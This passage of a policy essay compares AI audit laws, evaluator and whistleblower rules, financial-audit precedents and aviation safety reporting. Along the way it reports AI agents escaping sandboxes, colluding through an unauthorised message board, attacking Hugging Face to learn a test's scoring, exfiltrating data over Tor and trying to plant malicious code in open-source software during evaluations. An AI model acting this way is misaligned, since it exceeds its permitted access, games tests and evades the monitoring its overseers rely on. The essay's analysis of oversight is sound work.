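The Illinois law is the strongest of these. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the part of the Act on safety frameworks and public statements. The auditor describes and explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the models are safe.

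The audit's scope includes the developer's statements about safety, because the same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the developer's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and in good faith. An auditor who compares the framework with the logs may therefore find that the developer's public claims don't match the internal evidence. But the duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different part of the Act, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer has filed the required incident reports.

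Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. The developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow. It may not remove material just because it is embarrassing, though it will often be able to remove a description of a failed safeguard on cybersecurity grounds.

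Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in what they see too. It also exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to see some unredacted reports. If officials can see only what the public sees, the state gains less from the audit than it appears to, and the auditor has no duty to tell them what was redacted.

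An auditor might still prompt a report to the state by telling the developer what it found. Illinois's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. An auditor's written warning could supply those facts, and a developer that ignored it would struggle to claim later that it didn't know. This works only for incidents that meet the Act's narrow definition.

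The Act also requires the emergency agency to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. An auditor could presumably use it. But the Act's protections against retaliation cover employees, and nothing in the Act clearly overrides the confidentiality terms it lets developers impose on auditors. Most auditors would want legal advice before reporting an incident this way.

### California's two laws, the EU Code and the Accord

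Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 2029 anyone who sells or conducts an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with California law must join it. The auditor gives its report to the client and keeps the evidence for ten years, but does not have to send its findings to the state.

As enacted, AB 1405 also does not ban auditors from disclosing confidential information, so their contracts determine what they may disclose. Earlier versions of the bill would have banned such disclosure except in certain circumstances, and a 2025 California Assembly analysis listed confidentiality among the bill's minimum standards. Licensed accountants differ in that they can satisfy several of the law's requirements by following their profession's code of conduct, which generally forbids disclosing a client's confidential information without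 consent.

Under the whistleblower clause in AB 1405, an auditing firm may not stop its staff from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that the firm has broken the auditing rules. The clause does not apply if an auditor believes that the firm did honest work but that the client's model is dangerous.

SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), tells a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risk. Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, calls the framework voluntary, and no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their standards, methods, and changes in governance or funding that affect their independence. These reports will help the state judge the organisations, but they need not include what the organisations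 have learned about any developer.

SB 813 gives developers a modest reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard that the state has identified is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer would gladly show a court a clean audit, but if the audit is critical, the developer has created a document that a plaintiff will ask for.

The EU's Code of Practice makes more use of evaluators than the California laws do. Developers that sign it generally engage independent external evaluators for each new high-risk model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one they have already assessed. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access. Developers themselves send any available evaluators' reports to the European AI Office as part of their own file, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. If they used no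 outside evaluator, they must explain why.

For models already on the market, the Code comes closer to giving evaluators a right to speak. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing and publishing if they meet certain conditions, such as not misusing user data and following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publication would materially increase the risk. Aldermoor's evaluator was testing before release and saw an internal log, so this promise would probably not protect it.

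Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls and monitoring operate as intended. An independent committee of its board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

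Reporting to a board committee gets bad news past managers who might suppress it, but not outside the company. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so a company can choose a lenient assessor and an easy test.

Auditing firms have complained about this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both pieces come from people who sell audits and would gain from rules that made it harder for competitors to enter the market. They are probably still right, since a company that cares more about getting a certificate than about what the audit finds has reason to buy the cheapest audit.

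### Section 10A: a duty that auditors rarely use

Such duties have been tested for longer in financial auditing. Since 1995, section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act has required auditors of listed companies to escalate evidence of illegal acts. Auditors must also plan their work to have a reasonable chance of detecting illegal acts that would directly and materially affect the accounts, so they cannot avoid the duty by not looking.

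An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must tell management and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial. If the act materially affects the accounts, managers fail to correct it, and that failure would justify a qualified audit opinion or a resignation, the auditor must report to the full board. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and show the auditor that it has. If it does not, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within another business day, even if the auditor resigns. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what that report says.

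The company has a chance to report itself first, and the auditor goes to the regulator only if the company refuses. This should preserve more candour than an immediate duty to report would, because a manager who admits a problem early can still fix it without the SEC learning of it.

The final steps have produced few reports. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, counted 29 between 1996 and May 2003, or about four a year. Over much of the same period, it counted 919 times that companies corrected their accounts because of irregularities. Many of those corrections involved no crime, and others came to light without the auditor's help, but 29 reports is still few for a period that included Enron and WorldCom.

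Companies may have acted as soon as auditors raised a concern, in which case a low count is a sign of success. Auditors may also have avoided concluding that an act was illegal, since that conclusion starts a process likely to make them lose the client. The count does not distinguish between these explanations, because nobody outside the companies sees the warnings that go no further than management or the audit committee. An AI law that copied section 10A could avoid this problem by requiring auditors to tell the regulator each year how many warnings they had given, without naming clients.

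### BCCI: from a right to a duty

Britain at first allowed bank auditors to report to the supervisor but did not require them to. Under the Banking Act 1987, a bank's auditor could pass relevant information to the Bank of England, then the banking supervisor, without breaching its duty of confidence to the client.

In July 1991 supervisors closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) after years of large-scale fraud. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official inquiry, recommended in 1992 that auditors have a duty to report, and regulations imposed one in 1994. Broadly, a bank's auditor must tell the supervisor about anything it has learned that it reasonably believes is likely to be material to the supervisor's decisions about the bank. Later law extended similar duties to auditors of other financial firms.

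The Bank of England had commissioned BCCI's auditors, Price Waterhouse, to investigate, and their report led directly to BCCI's closure. The Bank acted within about two weeks of receiving it. A supervisor that can order an investigation does not have to wait for an auditor to decide that the evidence is bad enough to report. An AI regulator would need the power to send in an auditor with specific questions, which none of the US state laws clearly grants.

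A public count of reports under the British duty is hard to find, but the duty did not guarantee warnings. In 2011 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee concluded that bank auditors had either missed the growing dangers before the 2008 financial crisis or failed to alert the supervisor. Auditors can report only the problems they recognise, and many thought the banks were sound.

Accountants had objected that a duty to report would damage the trust between auditor and client. Nobody seems to have measured whether it did, in Britain or under section 10A. BCCI's managers deceived their auditors when the law allowed auditors to report but did not require it, so the people with the most to hide were already not being candid. Any loss of candour would have come from honest managers with doubtful cases, and a count of reports would not show it.

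The case for a reporting duty is also stronger in financial audit than in AI evaluation, because a listed company must have an auditor and so has to accept whatever duties the auditor carries. Illinois will require large AI developers to have auditors from 2028, but only for compliance audits. Elsewhere in the United States, a developer can respond to a reporting duty by refusing to let any auditor or evaluator in.

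### What invited outsiders added in 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR investigate what its agents had done. METR published its findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their unauthorised board. It also judged that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

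Outsiders can usefully add findings about an agent's motives. Because OpenAI had an interest in how the public understood its agents' reasons, its own account of them would have been less credible. But the two reports came out together, so it is hard to know what OpenAI would have published alone. Hugging Face had also already announced the breach, which left OpenAI with less to lose by giving an outsider access.

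METR's report did not reveal the German wiki. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI probably knew about the wiki by then, but there is no sign that METR did. An investigator invited to examine one incident depends on being told about others, unless its terms let it search the company's records for similar cases.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed its own failure in the July test, in which agents tried to get malicious code into open-source software. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents began acting on the open internet on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and staff ended every run within about an hour. AISI admits that it had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and caught the agents through general monitoring.

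The report includes details that an evaluator might have preferred to leave out. AISI was too slow to reconsider its internet access policy as models improved. Mistakes in some task instructions led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge legitimately, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the code, before publishing, and contacted others affected. It also planned an independent review by METR.

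AISI also named the models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. That leaves nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs with such actions, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall figure of 8% does not show this difference. AISI warns that the events were few and the conditions unusual, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so the rates are a poor guide to how either model behaves elsewhere.

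AISI is part of the British government, so it does not depend on developers' fees. It does depend on developers for access to models with safeguards switched off, but it still published its findings. A private evaluator under a strict non-disclosure agreement might have had to ask Anthropic before naming its model, and would also have had its own reputation to protect. This exposes a gap in laws that put the whole reporting duty on developers, because a reportable incident could happen during somebody else's test and the developer may not know about it unless the evaluator tells it.

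### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a long period instead of receiving one model for a few weeks. The evaluator can follow an alert from the log to the meeting where managers discuss it, so it relies less on what the developer tells it.

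An evaluator who works alongside a developer's engineers hears a lot in passing, because the engineers may treat the evaluator as a colleague and mention worries they would never put in a document for an auditor. A duty to report everything to government would put those conversations at risk. A visiting auditor would perhaps lose less, since they hear little gossip anyway. An evaluator who likes the engineers may also come to share their view of what is normal.

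Since the pledges, neither company appears to have published an embedded evaluator's findings, or terms setting out when the evaluator may go to a regulator without permission. Both have since signed the Accord, under which external assessors report to the board. A developer could admit an embedded evaluator, honour the Accord in full and still keep everything the evaluator learned inside the company. The terms on disclosure will therefore matter more than how many evaluators there are or where they work.

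### Three rules for Aldermoor's evaluator

Aldermoor hired its evaluator to test a model, and the evaluator happened to see the log of the escape. Suppose first that the law requires evaluators to report any sandbox escape to the regulator within three days. The regulator then learns of this escape, and Aldermoor has a strong reason to report it before the evaluator does. The evaluator can also tell an angry client that the law required the report.

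The reporting duty works once, after which Aldermoor knows what not to show and will probably run its next evaluation differently. It can give the evaluator remote access to the model and keep the logs to itself, or hire no evaluator. If the law also guarantees access to the logs, Aldermoor cannot respond this way, and the only information lost is what its engineers would have volunteered.

Now suppose that the evaluator has a right to report but no duty, and that the law voids any contract term restricting that right. Reporting a near miss that harmed nobody could lose the evaluator its next contract, so it will probably stay silent unless the escape is very serious or Aldermoor refuses to fix the server. But it can now press Aldermoor to make the repair, because both know it could go to the regulator. The right therefore has some value even if nobody uses it, though how much depends on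 the evaluator having other clients.

If the evaluator is barred from disclosing what it finds, Aldermoor has little to fear and may show it everything, including the two months of logs before the escape. The evaluator might find earlier escapes and explain how to stop them. But Aldermoor's published framework would still claim that its test environments have no route to the internet, and the evaluator would know this was false but be unable to say so. A regulator that saw the evaluator's name in Aldermoor's system card might even be reassured by it.

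## Staff: duties, protection and rewards compared

Aldermoor's four engineers read the log of the escape as part of their job, so they knew about it before company counsel, any regulator, or the company's evaluator, who saw the log by chance. The incident-reporting duties in California, New York, Illinois and the EU fall on companies, so an engineer who says nothing does not violate them. A lawmaker who wants engineers to come forward can order them to report, fine them for silence, protect them from retaliation, or pay them for reporting.

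Laboratory results gave little support to two predictions of simple economic theory: that an order to report achieves nothing without a penalty, and that a fine for silence works about as well as an equal reward for speaking.

### Orders, fines and rewards in experiments

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, put 505 people into groups of five and gave each person 100 points. One member could change the split to give themselves and a second member 120 points each, cut a third to 60 and leave the other two at 100. One of the two unaffected members did not see the change but could take points from whoever made it if somebody reported it. A member who reported it lost six points, which represented the trouble that whistleblowers bring on themselves.

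Some groups had no other incentive. In others, the experimenters told people they were obliged to report, or added a reward for reporting or a fine for silence. The table shows the share of people willing to report, by how the switch had affected them.

| | Gained | Unaffected | Lost | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No incentive** | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
| **Order only** | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |
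| **Reward of 10 points** | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
| **Reward of 50 points** | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| **Fine of 10 points** | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| **Fine of 50 points** | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |

Each figure for a single role comes from only 15 to 18 people, so small differences mean little. But an order alone clearly raised reporting and cost whoever gave it almost nothing. Fines worked somewhat better than rewards, and the size of the payment made no significant difference overall.

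The column for people who gained is probably the most relevant to AI developers, because many of their staff own company shares and would lose money if bad news delayed a release. Hardly any of the people who gained would report unprompted, and they were the only group for which a small reward worked much less well than a large one.

Fines would work less well outside the laboratory. In the experiment, every participant who was chosen to decide and stayed silent was fined, but a regulator cannot fine an engineer it does not know about. If it caught one silent engineer in ten, the fine of 50 points would mean an expected loss of five points, less than the six points an engineer would lose by reporting. Schmolke and Utikal therefore think rewards are the better choice when the authorities lack information, since people who want a reward identify themselves.

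*The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) surveyed a larger and more representative panel of over 2,000 employees. In the version that Schmolke and Utikal describe, each employee imagined discovering fraud by their employer and said what they would do. The fraud was always the same, but the law might offer protection, impose a duty to report, threaten a fine, or pay a high or low reward. Employees who felt strongly about the misconduct were about equally willing to report it whatever the law. Those who cared less were most willing when the law offered a high reward or threatened a fine. Schmolke and Utikal consider the differences in willingness between the legal regimes too small and inconclusive to guide policy.

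Respondents also expected to behave better than others would, which is a reason to distrust answers about hypothetical fraud. Schmolke and Utikal cite research that finds only a weak link between intending to report and reporting.

Tilton (2018), in *Women and Whistleblowing*, cites the finding that money mattered much more than a duty to report when people thought the misconduct was minor. A near miss may well seem minor to the engineer who sees it, since nobody was hurt. Moral motivation might therefore be enough to get staff to report the cover-up of a disaster but too weak to get them to report Aldermoor's escape, which would be more useful to know about in time.

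### When rewards backfire

Some of the best evidence outside the laboratory that financial rewards encourage whistleblowing comes from the False Claims Act, a US law that lets people who expose fraud against the government keep up to 30% of the money it recovers. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) cites a study of 216 corporate frauds, in which employees exposed 41% of cases where the Act could apply and 14% where it could not. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

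A reward scheme may achieve little if the rewards are small. According to Tilton, a 1988 US scheme for reporting insider trading limited rewards to 10% and made seven payments in two decades. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act replaced it with rewards of 10% to 30%, and the SEC received 3,923 tips in 2015 alone. But Dodd-Frank covers many more kinds of misconduct, so the higher percentage explains only part of the difference.

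Dodd-Frank rewards whistleblowers only if the penalties exceed $1 million. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) explains how such thresholds can do harm. In an experiment with 166 accounting students, a reward scheme made them more likely to expect a fraud to be reported if it was big enough to qualify, but less likely if it was too small. One explanation is that offering money makes people think about what they will get for reporting, so those who will get nothing see less reason to report.

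Dodd-Frank's reward scheme would be hard to copy into AI law because it pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single violation could never exceed that threshold. Even without a threshold, a 30% share would be at most $300,000, which is not much for a well-paid researcher who might never work in the industry again. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) suggests paying AI whistleblowers a larger share than the SEC does. But the reward has to stay below the penalty, because otherwise a company and its employee could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit. An effective reward scheme would therefore need much higher fines than SB 53 has. It would also offer nothing for reporting near misses that broke no law, since there would be no penalty to share.

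Large rewards might also lead managers to tell staff less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* summarises a theoretical model by Zheng and Nan in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could either fix it or report it to a regulator. The manager tells the worker when rewards are moderate, but keeps quiet when they are very large because the worker would probably report the defect. The defect is then neither reported nor fixed. Zheng points to Theranos, a blood-testing company whose founder tightly controlled information about its faulty machines.

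Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, presents another model with a turning point, in which rewards for external reporting first increase internal reporting and then reduce it. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* offers more reassuring survey evidence that people who care about others respond to rewards for external reporting but remain committed to raising problems internally. These people are the majority, so a moderate reward would probably not stop a developer's staff from using internal channels.

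### Protection and unfounded claims

Protection removes a reason to stay silent without adding a new reason to report. Shipman (2015), in *Protections, not money, can boost internal corporate whistleblowing*, reports research in which strong, reliable policies against retaliation encouraged employees to tell someone inside the company, while money did not necessarily do so, or at least not right away.

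Protection is also valuable to employees who have nothing to report. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) built this into a laboratory game in which an employer could break the rules, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor could investigate. The employer wanted to dismiss unproductive employees whether or not they had reported, but had reason to dismiss productive ones only if they had. The experimenters varied what an employee had to do to be protected from dismissal.

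When filing a report was enough to earn protection, employees reported more of the real misconduct, but unproductive employees also filed unfounded claims to save their jobs. Prosecutors noticed that reports had become less informative and responded to them less. As a result, employers broke the rules about as often as they had when employees had no protection. Protecting employees only if their report triggered an investigation changed little. When protection depended on an investigation confirming the misconduct, employees filed far fewer unfounded claims and employers behaved better.

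Takáts described the same problem in banks, where too many reports hide the important ones. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that US officials dismissed 56% of the nearly 28,000 whistleblower cases they decided between 2006 and 2016, although a dismissed case is not necessarily dishonest.

AI law should protect employees who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong, as most whistleblower laws do. An engineer who sees an agent behaving oddly may not be able to tell whether it was deceptive. If protection depended on the answer, a careful engineer would wait for proof that only the company could provide. A regulator can filter out some of the unfounded reports this standard allows by asking for evidence such as the date and location of a log, which an honest engineer can usually give but someone inventing a complaint cannot.

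Protection from the public may matter as well as protection from the employer. In the experiment in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, by Butler and colleagues, employees profited from their manager's lawbreaking at the expense of other participants. In some sessions, those participants could send a smiling or frowning face to anyone who reported the lawbreaking. The paper recommends paying whistleblowers and shielding them from public scrutiny when the harm is not visible. Most AI near misses cause no visible harm, so someone who exposes a sandbox escape that hurt nobody may seem disloyal and get less sympathy than someone who exposes a poisoned river.

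### Whether colleagues would still confide

At Aldermoor, four engineers discussed the log before anyone told the manager. If the law had required each of them to report any escape, the engineer who saw it first might have told nobody, because any colleague who heard about it would have had to report it or break the law.

Schmolke and Utikal's experiment cannot measure this, because everyone except the person with the power to punish learned of the misconduct automatically. Its figures can still be used in an example. Suppose four engineers have seen the log and, with no incentive, each has a 33% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is then about 80%. If an order to report raises each person's chance to 55% but also makes the first engineer keep the log private, the chance of a report falls to 55%, because only that engineer can report.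 A fine that raised that engineer's chance to 94% would more than make up for the others not knowing, but only if engineers expected the regulator to catch them for staying silent.

The calculation may exaggerate the benefit of talking to colleagues, because people who know about the same problem may each wait for someone else to act. Experiments on this effect have had conflicting results. The calculation also leaves out the effect on fixing problems. A reporting duty could make repair harder even if it produced more reports, because engineers who keep a problem private cannot ask colleagues for help.

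A duty to report can also discourage people from reporting late. Volokh argues in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law* that duties on witnesses may do harm when a witness delays or does nothing. An engineer who missed a three-day deadline and later decided to report would have to admit an offence to do so. A law could avoid this by forgiving late reports made before an investigation begins.

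Colleagues would have some reason to be wary of confiding in each other under any of the four approaches. For example, they might hesitate if the listener could earn a reward for reporting. But a duty leaves the listener no discretion, so anyone who looks into a concern before reporting it takes a legal risk.

If lawmakers want a personal duty to report anyway, it would probably do the least damage if it covered only a few named people, such as the executive responsible for safety. Engineers could then talk freely among themselves and would know when a conversation became official. But managers could keep the named executive ignorant, much as clients might avoid a lawyer who had to report them.

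### What the law protects

AI legislation has so far relied on protecting staff, with neither personal duties nor rewards.

| | Who is protected | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| **California: SB 53** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
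| **New York: Labor Law section 740** | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| **EU: Whistleblower Directive** | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors, trainees and former staff | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act |
| **US: AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending)** | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of federal law, a lapse in security, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

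Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Developers may not use contracts to prevent protected disclosures.

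Large developers must also provide an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. They must give an employee who files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and tell officers and directors about the reports at least quarterly, excluding any director accused in a report.

A second experiment by Schmolke and Utikal suggests a weakness in such channels. Among people hurt by the misconduct, 76% were willing to report it to someone who had also lost by it, but only 41% to someone who had gained. Their reluctance was justified, because recipients who had gained imposed very little punishment. A developer that benefits from releasing a model on time is in a similar position when an engineer reports a reason for delay, and anonymity protects the engineer without giving the developer a reason to act.

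The European AI Office launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025. Staff can use it to report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can reply through a secure inbox. The Directive's protection against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the tool, but would probably find it hard to enforce European employment protection against an American employer.

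New York's Attorney General has a portal where whistleblowers can send information, but their legal protection comes mainly from section 740. When Tilton wrote in 2018, that section protected only reports about public health or safety, and courts read it narrowly. Amendments that took effect in 2022 extended it to reports of any suspected breach of law, to reports of dangers that break no law, and to individual contractors. Although section 740 was not written with AI in mind, it covers more people and a wider range of information than SB 53.

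Senators from both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it is still pending. It would let staff take a complaint of retaliation to the Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and back pay. Contracts could not waive these rights. The bill would also protect someone who reports a failure to respond to a serious danger, whether or not the danger is illegal, and this is its most useful feature for near misses. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

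### People and facts left out

SB 53 protects only employees with particular responsibilities, so an engineer who maintains servers, or a salesperson who hears that a demonstration went badly, may not qualify. Contractors do not qualify, and LawAI pointed out that outside evaluators do not either. A developer could therefore unintentionally shrink the protected group by hiring an outside firm to test its models.

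California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap. It protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. But much of what worries AI staff is legal. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary protections were insufficient because they focused on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. SB 53 has since made some conduct illegal. It also protects reports of dangers that involve no breach of the law, but only those that could lead to a catastrophe as the Act defines it.

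*A Public Calling for Private Employees* describes a similar problem across US law. Protection is strongest for employees who help shareholders, for instance by exposing securities fraud or embezzlement, and weaker for those who raise ethical concerns about something profitable. AI staff may therefore be better protected if they describe a safety problem as a false statement to investors, when they can honestly do so.

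An Aldermoor engineer could try something similar. The escape harmed nobody and probably created no specific danger of 50 deaths, so SB 53 might not protect a report about it. But Aldermoor still states in its published framework that its test environments have no route to the internet, and SB 53 restricts misleading safety statements much as the Illinois law does, with an exception for statements made in good faith. Aldermoor may have believed the statement when it published the framework, but the engineer has a much better argument for protection once the company has read the log and left the statement in place. It seems odd that the engineer's job should depend on whether Aldermoor happened to publish that sentence, and a developer that publishes vaguer frameworks gives its staff less to rely on.

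### OpenAI's exit agreements and dismissals

Tilton observes that employees pay more attention to accounts of earlier whistleblowers' bad experiences than to a company's official encouragement to speak up.

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. For some, these shares were most of what they owned. Sam Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the provision allowing it to do so and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

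That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from talking to regulators and made them give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process. An agreement can silence people even if no one enforces it, because few would risk their savings to find out whether a clause is valid. SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, but a promise not to criticise the company in public could still be lawful.

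In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Developers need to be able to enforce confidentiality, because a description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker, and staff who chose their own recipients could leak almost anything and claim they did it for safety reasons.

The argument against the dismissals is that they are likely to discourage other researchers from speaking, including some with good reason to. An outside safety organisation may also understand a technical concern better than a prosecutor's office. The strength of these arguments depends on what the researchers shared and whether they could have taken it to an official recipient instead.

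SB 53 would probably not help employees in this position, even if they held the right kind of job and had found a catastrophic danger, because it does not list outside organisations as recipients. This matters most to staff who only want a second opinion, such as an engineer who is unsure whether a log shows anything serious and might reasonably want to ask an expert before accusing an employer. Beri and Baker propose an official body that would advise potential whistleblowers on whether they have good grounds. If that body employed people who could interpret logs, staff would have less need to ask outsiders.

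### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied 30 cases, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Where a fact was missing, they gave a range.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67%, and 43% to 57% suffered career damage. At least four people received death threats. Financial motives played a part in 27% of cases, but only four people had used a legal process that could have paid them, so the 27% figure does not show that rewards are ineffective.

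Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. Many problems therefore seem to be reported internally first, then taken outside when nothing happens. SB 53's monthly updates address this directly if they contain new information.

These cases are a poor guide to how often whistleblowing succeeds or brings retaliation, because Beri and Baker included only famous ones. An engineer whose manager listened and fixed the problem would not be on the list, nor would one who gave up. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, but anonymous whistleblowers are much less likely to become famous.

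The finding about moral motives has better support. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an analysis of survey answers from more than 42,000 US government employees, in which moral concerns mattered more than fear of reprisal. Loyalty to close colleagues was associated with less reporting. According to Chicago Booth Review, teaching employees about their rights and the available routes was one of the few organisational factors that seemed to matter, and was linked to whether they reported internally or externally. The respondents knew the survey was about ethics, which may have encouraged them to emphasise their principles.

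Many people at AI developers chose safety work because they care about the risks, so they probably have the moral motivation to report. Loyalty may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of motivation. Beri and Baker describe the industry as relatively tight-knit, so a researcher who reports an employer may also lose friends.

### What staff add to company reports

Staff can reveal what a company knew and when, and whether executives pressed people to keep quiet, as OpenAI's employees did in the case of the German wiki. They can also report that a published safeguard does not exist, or that a manager cancelled a test because of what it might find. Reports of cancelled tests are especially valuable because a company that didn't run the test has no finding to disclose.

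Corporate fraud gives some idea of how useful staff reports can be. Mechtenberg and colleagues report that, in a study of 216 frauds, employees uncovered 17%, more than the SEC, the auditors or the media did, even though most had a great deal to lose and little to gain.

But staff can report only what somebody has noticed. Nobody at Anthropic could have reported its agents' intrusions before the company searched its old evaluation runs. The whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied almost all understood the general scope of the wrongdoing, whereas an AI engineer may see one strange log and lack access to the others that would explain it. Reports can also come late. In the cases where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it typically lasted about three years, which is longer than many AI models stay in use.

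Regulators also need staff to read tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, with a whistleblower office of only 30 to 50 staff. An office for AI would receive far fewer, but each might take a specialist days to assess. A strong flow of tips could even weaken other checks. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing* models a regulator that expects whistleblowers and so investigates less when none comes forward, which gives auditors less reason to do careful work. A regulator that heard nothing from Aldermoor's staff might take their silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they could have stayed silent because they were contractors or had read about the dismissals at OpenAI.

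From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, with identities removed, alongside the emergency office's summary of incidents. If the Attorney General has received reports of escapes in a year when developers reported none, legislators will have evidence that developers' reporting duty misses events that their staff consider dangerous.

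## Confidential channels built for learning

The staff channels in California law lead to officials who can sue the developer. US aviation workers also have a channel run by a body that cannot punish anyone and uses their reports only to find hazards. Hospitals and, more recently, AI developers have tried similar channels. Confidentiality can attract reports that a regulator would probably never see, but it makes a channel harder for outsiders to check.

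### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

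The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, which gives them a reason not to report their mistakes to it. It therefore asked NASA, which has no such powers, to design and run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for the ASRS and decides what protection reporters receive.

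Anyone involved in aviation can file a report. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. Flight attendants sent 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260. NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, compared with about 400 in the system's early days.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

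1. The reporter files it online or by post. The top of the form is a strip with the reporter's name and address.
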